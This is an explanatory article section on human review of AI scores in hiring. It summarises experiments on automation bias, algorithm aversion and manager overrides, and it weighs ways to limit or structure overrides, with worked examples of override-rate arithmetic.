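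Participants chose White and non-White applicants at similar rates when they had no AI recommendations or balanced ones. When simulated recommendations moderately favoured one group, participants followed the AI's pattern almost exactly. In one condition, the AI favoured White applicants in 74% of cases and participants did so in 75%. With the most biased recommendations for high-status jobs, participants favoured the same group as the AI about 90% of the time.

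These participants had little chance of catching the bias by reading carefully. The four main applicants were about equally good, so participants couldn't tell from a single résumé that a recommendation was wrong. The bias was in the pattern of recommendations, which is hard to see from a few rounds. A recruiter who reviews one application at a time has the same difficulty, so an employer needs to look for this kind of error in the totals across many applications.

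Participants also missed a lot in four minutes. They chose the unqualified applicant in about 15% of all rounds, even though the AI never recommended that person. The researchers excluded these rounds, so the main results come from rounds in which people were paying at least some attention.

#### Recruiters who mostly ignored the AI

Reviewers had the opposite problem in an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany in 2023, half from HR and half from banking. The HR professionals chose one person to hire from each of 12 pairs of applicants. They earned more if the person they hired had done well on a timed adding task.

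Some participants got no AI advice. Others got advice from either a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality or a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told participants which model they had and warned that relying on the generic one could lead them to discriminate.

Participants chose the recommended applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if they had chosen at random, even when the AI rated that person much higher. They were just as likely to follow the generic model as the fair one, so the warning seems to have made no difference. Most would have earned more by always following either model. EU Policy Lab (2024), part of the Commission, summed up the result by saying that overseers "largely ignored AI advice".

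Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion. The generic model's advice still shifted choices towards men and Germans, though. These participants rejected a lot of advice but were no better at rejecting biased advice, so frequent overrides don't prove that reviewers are catching errors.

#### Recruiters with better and worse AI

Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, tested whether recruiters pay less attention when the AI is more accurate. In the experiment, 181 professional recruiters each reviewed 44 applications for a software engineering job and judged the applicants' maths ability. The applications used data from an international survey that had tested people's maths skills, so Dell'Acqua knew the right answers. One group of recruiters had an AI that was right about 85% of the time, another had one that was right about 75% of the time, a third had a perfect AI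 for comparison, and a fourth had none. Recruiters with an AI knew roughly how accurate it was.

The idea behind the experiment is that reading an application carefully takes effort, so a recruiter will do it only if the AI is likely enough to be wrong. Suppose a recruiter reads carefully only when the chance of an error is above 20%. The recruiter would read every application carefully with the 75% accurate AI, but would accept every recommendation from the 85% accurate AI, including the wrong ones. If careful reading always gave the right answer, the worse AI would lead to better decisions.

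The table shows the results for the last 32 applications, after a practice period. The last two rows are estimates calculated from the other rows, and Dell'Acqua doesn't report them.

| | No AI | 75% accurate AI | 85% accurate AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% |
| Time per application | 20 seconds | 30 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Recommendations followed | | 53% | 74% |
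| Detection rate (estimate) | | 95% | 52% |
| False override rate (estimate) | | 31% | 22% |

The false override rate, f, is the share of opened correct scores that the reviewer overrides. We can estimate f and the detection rate, d, from two results. Recruiters using the 85% accurate AI overrode 26.1% of its recommendations, so 0.15d + 0.85f = 0.261. They made the correct decision 74.4% of the time, so 0.15d + 0.85(1 − f) = 0.744. Solving these gives d = 0.52 and f = 0.22. The same method gives the figures for the 75% accurate AI.

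Recruiters with the less accurate AI spent about 60% longer on each application and caught nearly all of its errors, while those with the better AI caught only about half. This fits the theory that recruiters put in less effort when the AI is better, but effort may not explain the whole difference. A weaker AI probably makes more mistakes that are easy to spot, and a better AI's remaining errors may be hard for anyone to see.

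The experiment gives little reason to buy less accurate software. Collins (2024) points out in *Human-AI collaboration* that the recruiters with the 85% accurate AI would have been right 85% of the time if they had always followed it. Instead, they overrode so many correct recommendations that their accuracy fell to 74%. The two AI groups differed by only one percentage point in correct decisions, which could easily be due to chance. The less accurate AI had a clearer advantage on a second measure, which also counted how confident recruiters were, but that advantage was only borderline significant.

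Collins also notes that the instructions differed in more than the accuracy figure. They described the better AI as having performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, and the other as having performed "well" and made "some". This wording alone might have made recruiters more or less careful. The difference in time spent is much stronger evidence that how careful they were did differ.

### Why the results conflict

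Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop* (2024) notes earlier findings that people generally underuse algorithmic advice but sometimes rely on it so much that they don't correct its mistakes. The studies above are also mixed, and their differences probably have more to do with the task than with whether people trust AI.

Reviewers differed partly in whether they had information that the AI lacked. The call workers did, and they could often tell when the score was wrong. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, reviewers saw the same six facts about each applicant that the generic model used: gender, age, nationality, education, income and an interview score. They had no separate evidence to check its advice against, so they mostly relied on their own preferences.

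The strength of those preferences also matters. Participants in the University of Washington study had to choose quickly between equally qualified people, and the recommendation gave them an easy way to decide. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment stated which characteristics they considered important before they saw any applicants, which may have made them more willing to go against the AI.

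People's stated opinions of AI are a poor guide to how they will use it. Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux (2022), in *Should I Trust the Artificial Intelligence to Recruit?*, found that recruiters trusted recommendations from human experts more than those from AI. But distrust doesn't necessarily protect against bad advice. In the study by Wilson and colleagues, even participants who said the AI's recommendations were poor were about 45% less likely to favour White applicants for high-status jobs when the AI strongly favoured the other group.

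The detection rate therefore depends on the tool, the job and the kind of error, and an employer has to measure it for its own recruiters, for example with test applications that contain known errors. A high detection rate is useful only if the false override rate is much lower, because recruiters who often override scores, right or wrong, will also catch many errors.

### Showing the original documents

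The hotline study suggests that reviewers should see the source documents as well as the software's version of them. The original résumé should be open next to the score by default, because a recruiter with hundreds of applications is unlikely to open another tab for each one.

Documents help less when the error is a matter of judgement. In interviews after the Joint Research Centre's experiment, participants said they were better than AI at judging people's softer qualities and individual circumstances. They may be, but they need evidence to judge from, such as a recorded interview or a conversation with the applicant.

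### Giving reasons for the score

Many tools explain their scores. The experiment by Lane and colleagues, led from Harvard Business School, suggests that explanations can make reviewers less critical, even though they might seem likely to help reviewers find mistakes. In 2024, the experiment had 228 evaluators screen 48 entries to the health competition run by MIT Solve, a programme that supports social entrepreneurs. Seventy-two were experts connected with MIT Solve, and 156 were students or recent graduates. They had two and a half minutes per entry. Each evaluator worked under two of three conditions: no AI, GPT-4's recommendations alone, or the recommendations with written reasons.

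The effect of the reasons depended on whether the criterion was objective or subjective. On objective criteria, such as whether the entrant had built a prototype, a GPT-4 recommendation to reject made evaluators about 20 percentage points more likely to reject the entry, with or without reasons. On subjective criteria, such as whether the entry was good enough to be worth an outside reviewer's time, the recommendation raised the chance of rejection by 20 points without reasons and by 32 points with them.

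The written reasons were therefore most persuasive where they were hardest to check. They affected experts about as much as non-experts. They also weren't a reliable account of how GPT-4 reached its result, since a language model produces explanations the same way as any other text and can write a convincing justification for a bad recommendation.

Agreeing with the AI more often isn't necessarily a mistake, and subjective criteria have no definite right answer. But Lane and colleagues compared the choices with outside judges' ratings and found that evaluators who saw recommendations without reasons had picked better entries than either other group. The entries were not job applications, so the results may not fully apply to hiring.

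When GPT-4 recommended rejection on an objective criterion and gave reasons, evaluators who clicked the mouse more while reviewing the entry were more likely to override it. They may have been checking the stated reason against the entry, or they may have already disagreed and looked harder for evidence.

The safest explanation for a hiring tool to give is probably one that points to evidence. "No management experience found" is useful if the recruiter can see which part of the résumé the software relied on, but "Lacks leadership potential" is much harder to check, however persuasive the explanation. De-Arteaga and colleagues raise a similar concern about the hotline, where showing staff the tool's inputs might have helped them discover the glitch but might also have stopped them from looking at the original records.

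### Asking for the reviewer's rating first

Another option is to hide the score until the reviewer has rated the application. Several evaluators at MIT Solve said in interviews that they would prefer to form their own opinion before seeing the AI's. Lane and colleagues think this could encourage critical thinking, especially on subjective criteria, but warn that it would take more time and effort.

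The idea is plausible, but none of these experiments tested it directly. In the closest one, by the Joint Research Centre, all participants stated their general preferences before seeing the AI's advice, and then followed it very little. If asking for a rating first has the same effect, recruiters might override more correct scores as well as more wrong ones.

Hiding the score is most useful when recruiters check a sample of applications from below the cut-off. It achieves little if they know that the whole sample scored badly, so the employer can mix in some high-scoring applications and show the scores only after the recruiter has rated them all. The sample is small, so the extra time should be manageable.

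### Time and training

Reviewers need enough time to check a score against the evidence. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite earlier research in which time pressure and complex tasks made people rely more on automated advice. In Dell'Acqua's experiment, the recruiters who caught the most errors also took the longest, at about 30 seconds per application. This doesn't prove the extra time was the cause. Those applications were also short and tested only one skill, so a full résumé with several criteria should take longer. Ashby's vice president averaged 14 seconds per application, which would leave little time to notice a missing job.

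It makes sense for recruiters to spend more time on some applications than others. A recruiter might need only a few seconds to confirm that an applicant lacks a compulsory licence, but several minutes to decide whether unusual experience meets a requirement. A fixed target for applications per hour discourages recruiters from varying their time in this way.

Training seems to achieve little if it consists only of instructions. The manager in the ICO's example knew about the duty to review every score, and the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment knew that the generic model could discriminate. Neither acted much differently as a result. Wilson and colleagues instead had some participants take a test of unconscious associations between race and status before choosing applicants. This appeared to make them up to 13% more likely to choose people who didn't fit the stereotype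 for the job, but the individual comparisons were not statistically significant.

Practice with feedback is more promising. In the Joint Research Centre's interviews, participants complained that they never learned whether their decisions or the AI's had been right, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to override. Dell’Acqua gave all the recruiters 12 practice applications and told them after each one whether their decision was correct. Since everyone got the same practice, the experiment can't show how much it helped.

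The hotline's call workers had learned to judge cases before they had a score to rely on, and De-Arteaga and colleagues don't know whether people hired later would do as well. An employer could have new recruiters assess applications without the AI for their first few weeks, and compare their ratings with those of experienced colleagues before showing them any scores.

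## Whether overriding improves hiring, and how much freedom to allow

Suppose a hotel's screening software gives a low score to an applicant for a receptionist job, but the recruiter phones the applicant anyway and then offers an interview. The recruiter may have learned that the applicant ran the front desk of a family guesthouse, which the résumé doesn't mention. Or the recruiter may have warmed to someone who supports the same football team, or may wrongly believe that confident talkers always make good receptionists. The record shows the same override in all three cases.

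This makes it hard to decide how much freedom recruiters should have. If the hotel forbids overrides, it will miss people whose strengths the software can't detect, but if it allows them all, favouritism and mistakes will also affect its choices. The hotel can learn more from how well its new receptionists do the job than from asking recruiters about their overrides, because most people believe their own reasons are good.

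### A study of 445 hiring managers

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) is the source of the earlier finding about managers who often hired against a job test. The study covers 15 firms that hired for the same kind of low-skilled service job, which the researchers couldn't name but compare to data entry, test grading and call-centre work.

Applicants spent 30 to 60 minutes on an online questionnaire about their technical skills, personality, cognitive skills and likely reactions to situations at work. An algorithm compared their answers with those of earlier workers and rated about 48% of applicants green, 32% yellow and 20% red. The firms encouraged managers to consider the colour but let them hire whomever they preferred.

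The test was introduced at different locations at different times, so the researchers could check whether it was useful. Workers hired with the test stayed about 25% longer than those hired without it. Since managers were always free to ignore the colours, this gain came from the test and the managers together.

After testing began, the firms hired about 91,000 people from roughly 400,000 applicants. The researchers used these hires to compare managers who often went against the test with managers who rarely did.

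### The exception rate

Hoffman and colleagues count an exception whenever a manager hires a yellow applicant and leaves a green one unhired, or hires a red applicant and leaves a yellow or green one unhired. They group the applicants whom one manager considered at one location in one month into a pool, and count every such pair in it. They then divide the total by the largest number of exceptions the manager could have made:

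exception rate = [yellow hired × green unhired + red hired × (green unhired + yellow unhired)] ÷ maximum possible exceptions

Suppose a manager has three jobs to fill from a pool of five green, three yellow and two red applicants. The manager would make the most exceptions by hiring both red applicants and one yellow. Each red hire would pass over five green and two yellow applicants, and the yellow hire would pass over five green ones, for a total of 7 + 7 + 5 = 19 exceptions.

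| People hired | Exceptions | Exception rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 green | 0 | 0% |
| 2 green, 1 yellow | 3 | 16% |
| 2 green, 1 red | 6 | 32% |
| 1 yellow, 2 red | 19 | 100% |

Dividing the number of exceptions by the maximum possible makes applicant pools easier to compare. A manager whose applicants are all green can't make any exceptions, while one with few green applicants and many vacancies has to hire some yellow ones.

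The average exception rate was 22%. One hire can count as several exceptions, so this is not the share of hires that went against the test. The rate varied a lot between managers, with a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points.

### Shorter job tenure after more exceptions

Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. An exception rate one standard deviation higher was associated with 6 to 7% shorter job tenure, depending on the factors controlled for. After testing began, completed jobs lasted 116 days on average, so the difference is about a week. Hoffman and colleagues estimate that workers would stay about 15% longer at a firm whose managers rarely made exceptions (10th percentile) than at one whose managers often did (90th percentile).

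The test also lengthened tenure less at locations with many exceptions. The gain was about 26% at a location with an average exception rate, but only about 10% where the rate was one standard deviation higher.

These comparisons could mislead if some managers had weak green applicants. The researchers therefore looked at applicants whom a manager first passed over but hired in a later month. Green and yellow applicants who had lost out to a red one stayed about 14% and 12% longer than that person. Green applicants who had lost out to a yellow one stayed about 4% longer, a difference that could be due to chance. If the managers had known something useful when they made these exceptions, the people they picked first should have stayed longer.

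The researchers had hourly output data for about a quarter of the workers, and found no sign that managers who made more exceptions hired more productive people. The data don't support the idea that these managers were choosing faster workers who happened to leave earlier.

### Why the results suggest bias or mistakes

Hoffman and colleagues use a simple model to interpret these results. A manager values each applicant at (1 − k)a + kb, where a is how good a worker the applicant would be and b is anything else that appeals to the manager. k measures the manager's bias, from 0 for none to 1 for a manager who ignores quality. The manager can only roughly estimate a, from the résumé and interview.

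A manager with no bias hires a yellow applicant over a green one only when that impression is good enough to outweigh the difference in colour, so these exceptions improve hiring on average. As k rises, more of the exceptions depend on b, which has nothing to do with the work. Honest mistakes have the same effect in the model, because a manager who overrates confidence makes the same choices as one who simply likes confident people.

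Managers make more exceptions when they are more biased, but also when they are better informed, so a high exception rate can't be explained without comparing how the hires turned out. If managers made exceptions only because they had useful knowledge, those who made the most exceptions should have had the best hires. Their hires were worse, so bias or mistakes must have played a part.

### Limits of the study

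The researchers could see who started work but not who received an offer. If every green applicant turned the job down and the manager then hired a yellow one, the data would wrongly show exceptions. The results held in pools with at least as many green applicants as hires, where this is less likely but still possible.

Hoffman and colleagues compared managers at the same location with similar applicant pools, but did not randomly assign them to make many or few exceptions, so managers with high exception rates may have differed in other ways. Measuring success by tenure also favours the test, since the vendor designed the test partly to reduce turnover.

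These workers did one simple task on their own, and the managers who hired them generally didn't supervise them afterwards. The researchers suggest that a manager's impressions may be more useful in skilled jobs with complex tasks. They also warn that limits on overrides could demoralize managers and would be bad for those who do have valuable information.

Finally, all 445 managers were free to override, so the study can't show what would happen if they weren't. *Decision Traces* (2026), a paper on hiring insurance agents, nevertheless cites it as showing that removing managers' discretion improves the quality of hires. The study suggests the weaker claim that some managers used their discretion badly. A ban on overrides would also have prevented any good ones.

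In the 2026 interview with Analysis Group, Hoffman says that overrides may not always add value, and that how often they do depends on how employers design and monitor the tools and the hiring process. Hoffman doesn't think algorithms should replace human decisions entirely, and recommends that firms "actively guide human judgment" instead.

### Combining evidence by formula or by judgement

Psychologists have studied a closely related choice for decades, which is how to combine information about an applicant, such as test results, interview ratings and work history. An employer can use a formula that gives each item a fixed weight, or ask an expert to consider everything and reach an overall judgement.

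*Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) compared the two methods across 25 samples from 17 studies. It measured how closely each method's predictions matched later results, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match.

| Outcome | Formula | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
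| Advancement at work | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Students' grades | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic results | 0.47 | 0.46 |

The formula's figure for job performance is more than 50% higher than the experts', even though the experts knew the jobs and organizations and often had more information about the applicants than the formula used. Under the strictest statistical correction, the formula's advantage disappeared for two of the five outcomes, but the experts' judgement did not do better than the formula on any of them.

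Inconsistency seems to be a large part of the problem. An expert may give work history a lot of weight for one applicant and much less for the next, depending on what stands out. Kuncel and colleagues cite earlier research in which a formula that copied an expert's usual weights made better predictions than the expert, simply because it applied them the same way every time. Experts sometimes notice things a formula misses, but these insights added little or nothing to their accuracy.

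Supporters of expert judgement argue that a formula can become outdated as jobs change. Kuncel and colleagues reply that the main requirements of jobs have been quite stable and that formulas still work well when their weights are somewhat wrong. If a job did change a lot, they would ask experts for new weights to use in the formula. They say employers with too few hires to calculate weights from their own data can take them from published research or the average opinion of several experts.

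This is good evidence against letting recruiters override a score because of a general feeling about the applicant, but much weaker evidence against letting them correct a misread résumé. A formula works only if its inputs are right, and the studies didn't test whether experts could notice that a job had been left out. Kuncel and colleagues note that people are good at gathering information and less good at combining it, which is another reason for recruiters to correct a single criterion and let the software recalculate the total.

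An employer still has to check that an AI score predicts performance in the job, because the research doesn't show that every score does. The check is especially important if a vendor developed the score for different work.

### Advice that complements the reviewer

McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, tested what happens when people and software have different information. In a 2026 version of the paper, they report an online game in which 1,083 people each made hiring decisions about 25 imaginary applicants. Participants could earn a bonus for hiring good applicants and rejecting bad ones.

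Participants could see which role each applicant wanted. All the engineering applicants were good, along with 60% of those for sales and 40% of those for communications. The algorithm had the applicant's personality type, labelled A to E, but not the role. Someone who used either the role or the type alone as well as possible would have been right 76% of the time. Participants had a chart showing how role and type related to applicant quality.

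The "predictive" version of the algorithm recommended the decision that was most often right for each type, which meant hiring types B to E and rejecting type A. Designers usually build such tools this way, but the method doesn't account for what the participants already knew. Type E applicants were good on average only because the group included engineers, whom participants could recognize as good without help.

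The "complementary" version left the engineers out of the calculation and recommended rejecting type E, which was worse advice for engineers but better for everyone else. Two other versions, called triage, gave no recommendation for types B and C, leaving participants to decide.

| Advice | Correct decisions | Decisions against the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5% | |
| Predictive | 76.2% | 19.7% |
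| Triage | 78.8% | 23.5% |
| Complementary triage | 80.1% | 28.2% |
| Complementary | 81.6% | 25.6% |

With predictive advice, participants did about as well as the algorithm would have done alone. With complementary advice, they did better and overrode the advice more often, and many of these overrides were correct decisions to hire engineers. The managers in Hoffman and colleagues' study had worse results when they overrode more, but they were relying on their own impressions rather than a clear fact that the test lacked.

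The game was much simpler than real hiring. Participants knew exactly what information the algorithm lacked and had a chart showing what that information meant. Even so, 376 of the 961 people who received advice misunderstood something about how their version worked. The benefits of complementary advice were larger among those who understood it, so recruiters should know which information their tool uses.

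McLaughlin and Spiess cite a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, which found that people and AI together performed worse on average than whichever was better alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks where people had to make a decision. In Dell'Acqua's study of hiring, recruiters with the better AI did worse than that AI would have done alone.

To develop complementary advice, an employer could have recruiters assess past applicants without a score, find the kinds of applicant the recruiters often misjudge, and show recommendations only for those. But it would have trouble knowing which rejections were wrong because of selective labels, meaning that it sees job performance only for the people it hired.

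*Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity* (2025) describes a related shortlisting algorithm, which selects candidates whom hiring managers would probably overlook but who are still competitive by the managers' own criteria. The algorithm was meant to make hiring more diverse, and in the paper's tests it did so with little loss of candidate quality. The same method might help managers find good applicants they would otherwise miss, whatever the reason.

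### Ways to limit overrides

An employer can limit overrides without banning them all. The studies above didn't compare different limits in real hiring, so the case for each depends partly on theory and on experiments with other tasks.

Objective evidence may make a difference only if managers' discretion is limited. *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs* (2026) reports a large experiment in which researchers randomly assigned credentials to job applicants and recorded which ones employers called back. Credentials that made a callback more likely narrowed the gaps between groups only in jobs where employers evaluated applicants in a structured way. The experiment didn't involve AI scores, and jobs differ in other ways too, but it suggests that managers may disregard good evidence if nothing requires them to use it.

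#### Requiring a reason

Requiring recruiters to give a reason for an override takes little effort and leaves the decision with them. A colleague can check a reason like "Ran a guesthouse front desk for three years", but not one like "Great energy". A recruiter who can't think of a better reason than the second might reconsider the override.

Recruiters can get around this limit because people can usually find a respectable reason for a decision they have already made. The football fan's recruiter could write "strong communication skills" and even believe it. The limit also slows corrections down. Employers can reduce both problems by asking for one specific piece of evidence instead of a long explanation.

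#### Asking a second person to approve

Requiring a colleague's approval can stop overrides that reflect one recruiter's tastes. Suppose a recruiter makes 20 overrides, 12 right and 8 wrong, and a colleague approves 90% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. About 11 right overrides and 3 wrong ones go ahead. The share of overrides that are right rises from 60% to 77%, but about one good correction is lost and the colleague has to spend time on 20 extra reviews.

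Requiring a colleague to approve overrides works only if the colleague examines the evidence independently. Someone who reads only the recruiter's explanation will probably approve nearly everything, and someone who trusts the score too much will reject good corrections. A colleague who shares the recruiter's prejudices won't catch them. Approval also takes time, and a good applicant may accept another job while waiting.

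Requiring approval doesn't necessarily make overrides rare. Call workers at the child-welfare hotline left about a third of the mandatory cases uninvestigated, even though each decision needed a supervisor's approval. In hiring, it probably makes sense to require approval only for the decisions that are hardest to reverse, such as rejecting a high-scoring applicant without an interview.

#### Limiting the size of a change

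An employer could let recruiters change a score by no more than, say, 10 points. A limit this tight may still satisfy some recruiters, since experiments suggest that people value even a little control.

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015) that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake. The same researchers looked for a remedy in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016).

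In the first of three experiments, 288 people predicted how high school students had ranked on a maths test, and could earn up to $5 for accuracy. They could use a statistical model, but the researchers told them its predictions were wrong by 17.5 percentiles on average. Some participants had to accept all the model's predictions or none. Others could adjust each prediction by up to 10 percentiles, or replace 10 of the 20 predictions with their own. A final group saw the predictions and could use them however they liked.

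People were much more likely to choose the model when they could modify its predictions, and their predictions were more accurate as a result. How much they could change the predictions made surprisingly little difference to their choice. In a later experiment, participants were about as satisfied with limited changes as with unlimited ones. The limits also led to better predictions in the long run, after participants had received feedback.

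A limit on the size of overrides suits small differences of opinion, but it can prevent a recruiter from correcting a serious error. With a 10-point limit on each criterion, the call centre's recruiter could have raised the shift coordinator's score for managing staff only from 30 to 40, not to 75. The total would have reached 64, one point below the cut-off. The employer should therefore exempt from the limit any mistake that the recruiter can prove from the application, such as a job the AI missed or a date it misread.

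#### Capping the number of exceptions

A simple cap, such as one exception for every ten hires, forces a recruiter to save exceptions for the strongest cases. But the number of justified overrides varies over time. If the software misreads a batch of résumés in March, the recruiter will need far more exceptions that month than in April. Some recruiters may also use all their exceptions just because they have them.

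*Selecting Applicants* (Frankel, 2021) offers a more flexible version. The employer sets a minimum average score, and the manager can hire anyone as long as the hires together meet it. Suppose the hotel needs five receptionists with an average score of at least 70. The recruiter can hire someone who scored 50 if the other four scored high enough to make up for it, such as 70, 72, 78 and 80.

The minimum should be higher for managers who are more biased or know less. Frankel assumes that managers learn something useful about each applicant that the employer can't observe, and that they also have personal preferences. The employer can't separate the two for any one applicant, so it should discount the manager's enthusiasm. When both follow a normal distribution, the best estimate of an applicant's quality is

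m + r(u − m)

where m is the quality that the score predicts, u is the manager's own valuation, and r is the share of the variation in the manager's valuations, among applicants with the same score, that comes from real information.

Suppose the score predicts a quality of 60, the manager values the applicant at 80, and the hotel could easily find someone else worth 65. If half of the variation comes from information, the best estimate is 60 + 0.5 × 20 = 70, and the hotel should hire the applicant. If only a fifth does, the estimate is 64, and the hotel should hire the other person instead.

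Frankel shows that, under certain conditions, an employer who doesn't know how biased or well informed a manager is can still do best by setting a single minimum for the average score of the people hired. Managers who are more biased or better informed will hire people whose average score is right at the minimum, while those with little bias and little information of their own will choose people with higher scores anyway.

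The theory assumes many applicants and hires. If the hotel wants only one receptionist, a minimum average is just a cut-off, so the hotel would need to apply the average to all hires over several months. It also needs to use corrected scores when the software has made a clear mistake. Otherwise, a recruiter who hires an applicant whose résumé the software misread would have to make up for that error with higher-scoring hires.

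#### Allowing overrides in one direction only

An employer could let recruiters advance low-scoring applicants but not reject high-scoring ones before an interview. Wrongly advancing someone usually leads to one extra interview, whereas the employer will probably never discover a wrong rejection.

Letting recruiters advance low-scoring applicants but not reject high-scoring ones leaves wrongly high scores uncorrected. An applicant who games the software with hidden text would be sure of an interview, even if the recruiter noticed the trick. Recruiters could also use their freedom to help friends or people like themselves, while equally good applicants with the same low scores stay rejected. The number of interviews grows too, if recruiters advance many people and can't remove any.

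The opposite rule lets recruiters reject high scorers but not advance low scorers. This saves interview time and may suit a compulsory requirement, such as a licence to practise. It seems a poor choice for ordinary criteria, because qualified applicants who score below the cut-off stay rejected.

### Letting recruiters choose the weights

Employers can also give recruiters more influence before the software scores anyone. Neumann (2020) distinguishes between letting decision makers choose the weights in a formula and letting them adjust its predictions afterwards. In screening software, recruiters do the first by editing the role profile and the second by overriding individual scores.

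Formulas usually predict better than people do, but people dislike giving up control to them. *The autonomy‐validity dilemma in mechanical prediction procedures*, by Neumann and colleagues, examined this problem in two experiments with 342 participants in total. Participants preferred choosing the formula's weights or adjusting its predictions to having no say. Both options generally led to slightly more accurate predictions than participants' judgement alone.

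The researchers also told some participants how well each piece of information predicted the result. This slightly improved accuracy when participants chose weights, but not when they adjusted predictions. People choosing weights only have to use the information once, because the formula then applies it to everyone, while people adjusting predictions have to apply it to each case themselves. Kuncel and colleagues found that people do this inconsistently.

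Other work by Neumann supports giving people some control. *Implementing evidence-based assessment and selection in organizations*, a review by Neumann, Niessen and Meijer, identifies training and a role in designing the method as promising ways to get employers to use better selection methods. But a summary of Neumann's doctoral research, published by the graduate school IOPS, reports that the effect of training was short-lived. Giving people some autonomy in designing or using an algorithm worked better, making them more positive about it and improving their decisions.

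A hotel manager who thinks the software undervalues experience with guests could raise the weight of that criterion for every applicant. This is usually better than adding points only for applicants the manager likes. Recruiters still need overrides for résumés the software misreads.

### When to allow more or less freedom

The right amount of freedom depends on the job, the tool and the reviewer.

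| | More freedom | Less freedom |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer's information | Relevant facts that the software lacks | The same résumé that the software read |
| The score | Nobody has tested it for this job | It predicts results better than the reviewers do |
| The work | Skilled and varied, often in a team | Simple tasks that people do alone |
| Feedback | The reviewer works with new hires and sees how they do | The reviewer never hears about them again |
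| A wrong override | Costs one extra interview | Leads to a final rejection or a bad hire |

These conditions can conflict. A hiring manager for a senior engineering job may know far more about the work than the software's scores reflect, but may also favour people from a former employer. In that case, the manager could have wide freedom over whom to interview, while a second person approves the final choice.

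Whether overriding improves hiring probably depends most on the reviewer's information. The hotline's call workers and the participants in the hiring game both had evidence they could cite. An employer could check each override for such evidence. A recruiter who can identify a fact that the software missed or misread should be able to correct the score quickly and without approval. A limit is more reasonable when the recruiter has seen the same facts as the software and just disagrees with the score.

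An employer can also give some recruiters more freedom than others. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that firms might limit discretion particularly for managers whose frequent exceptions are associated with worse hires. The firms in their study had good data for this because they averaged about 200 hires per manager. A recruiter who hires ten people a year may have a bad year by chance, so it would be unfair to restrict that person based on those results alone. A smaller employer could start with the same limits for everyone and have experienced colleagues review a sample of each recruiter's overrides before changing anyone's limits.

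## What an override rate shows

The override rate is the number of overrides divided by the number of scores. It is the easiest measure of an override process to collect, because most tools log changed scores. On its own, it can't prove whether the AI is accurate or whether recruiters are checking it properly, because it mixes the AI's mistakes with the recruiters' mistakes. A low rate could mean that the AI is accurate or that recruiters approve whatever it recommends, and a high rate could mean that the AI is bad or that recruiters are checking it properly.

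### The formula

The override rate among applications that reviewers open depends on the share of scores that are wrong (e), the detection rate (d) and the false override rate (f).

override rate = e·d + (1 − e)·f

The first part, e·d, covers overrides that correct a wrong score, and the second, (1 − e)·f, covers those that replace a right one. A score counts as wrong here only if it puts the applicant on the wrong side of the cut-off.

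Suppose a supermarket chain gets 1,000 applications for assistant manager jobs. The software passes 200 applicants, of whom 130 are qualified, and fails 800, of whom 50 are qualified. It has therefore made 120 errors, with 70 scores too high and 50 too low. Recruiters open the applications of everyone who passed and of 100 applicants who failed, 20 of whom are qualified. In the applications they open, they override 60% of the wrong scores and 10% of the right ones.

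| | Passes | Fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores opened | 200 | 100 | 300 |
| Wrong scores opened | 70 | 20 | 90 |
| Wrong scores overridden | 42 | 12 | 54 |
| Right scores overridden | 13 | 8 | 21 |
| All overrides | 55 | 20 | 75 |

Since 90 of the 300 opened scores are wrong, e is 30%, and the override rate is 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 25%. Of the 75 overrides, 54 are right, so override precision is 72%. Total errors fall from 120 to 87.

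After the overrides, 165 people advance to interviews instead of 200, and the qualified share rises from 65% to 78%. But the number of qualified people who advance falls from 130 to 129, because the recruiters reject 13 qualified applicants who had passed and advance only 12 who had failed. Another 38 qualified applicants stay below the cut-off, and the recruiters never read 30 of their applications.

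### Opened scores or all scores

The 75 overrides are 25% of the scores recruiters opened but 7.5% of all 1,000. The 25% measures how often recruiters disagree with the AI when they look at an application, and the 7.5% measures how much of the AI's output they change.

The two figures can move in opposite directions. If the recruiters had opened only the passes, they would have made 55 overrides. Overrides would have risen to 27.5% of opened scores but fallen to 5.5% of all scores. An employer should report both figures, along with its review coverage, and ask vendors which one they use.

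The employer also has to decide what counts as an override. Some tools let users change the same score several times, so counting applicants makes more sense than counting changes. The count should exclude scores that recruiters enter for people the AI never rated, as well as rejections made because the job is already filled.

### The same rate with the opposite result

Suppose a rival supermarket chain has better software, and only 10% of the 300 scores its recruiters open are wrong. The recruiters override 70% of the wrong scores, a larger share than at the first chain, but they also override 20% of the correct ones. That makes 21 overrides of wrong scores and 54 of correct scores. The total is again 75, or 25%, but this time the overrides increase the number of errors among the opened scores from 30 to 63.

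Overrides reduce errors only if more than half of the overrides are correct, that is, if e·d is greater than (1 − e)·f. This condition gets harder to meet as the software improves, because reviewers have fewer errors to find and more correct scores that they could change by mistake.

| Share of opened scores that are wrong | How many times higher than f must d be? |
|---|---|
| 30% | More than 2.3 |
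| 10% | More than 9 |
| 5% | More than 19 |

The first chain's detection rate is 6 times its false override rate, which is enough when 30% of scores are wrong. The rival chain's detection rate is only 3.5 times its false override rate, and it needs to be more than 9 times.

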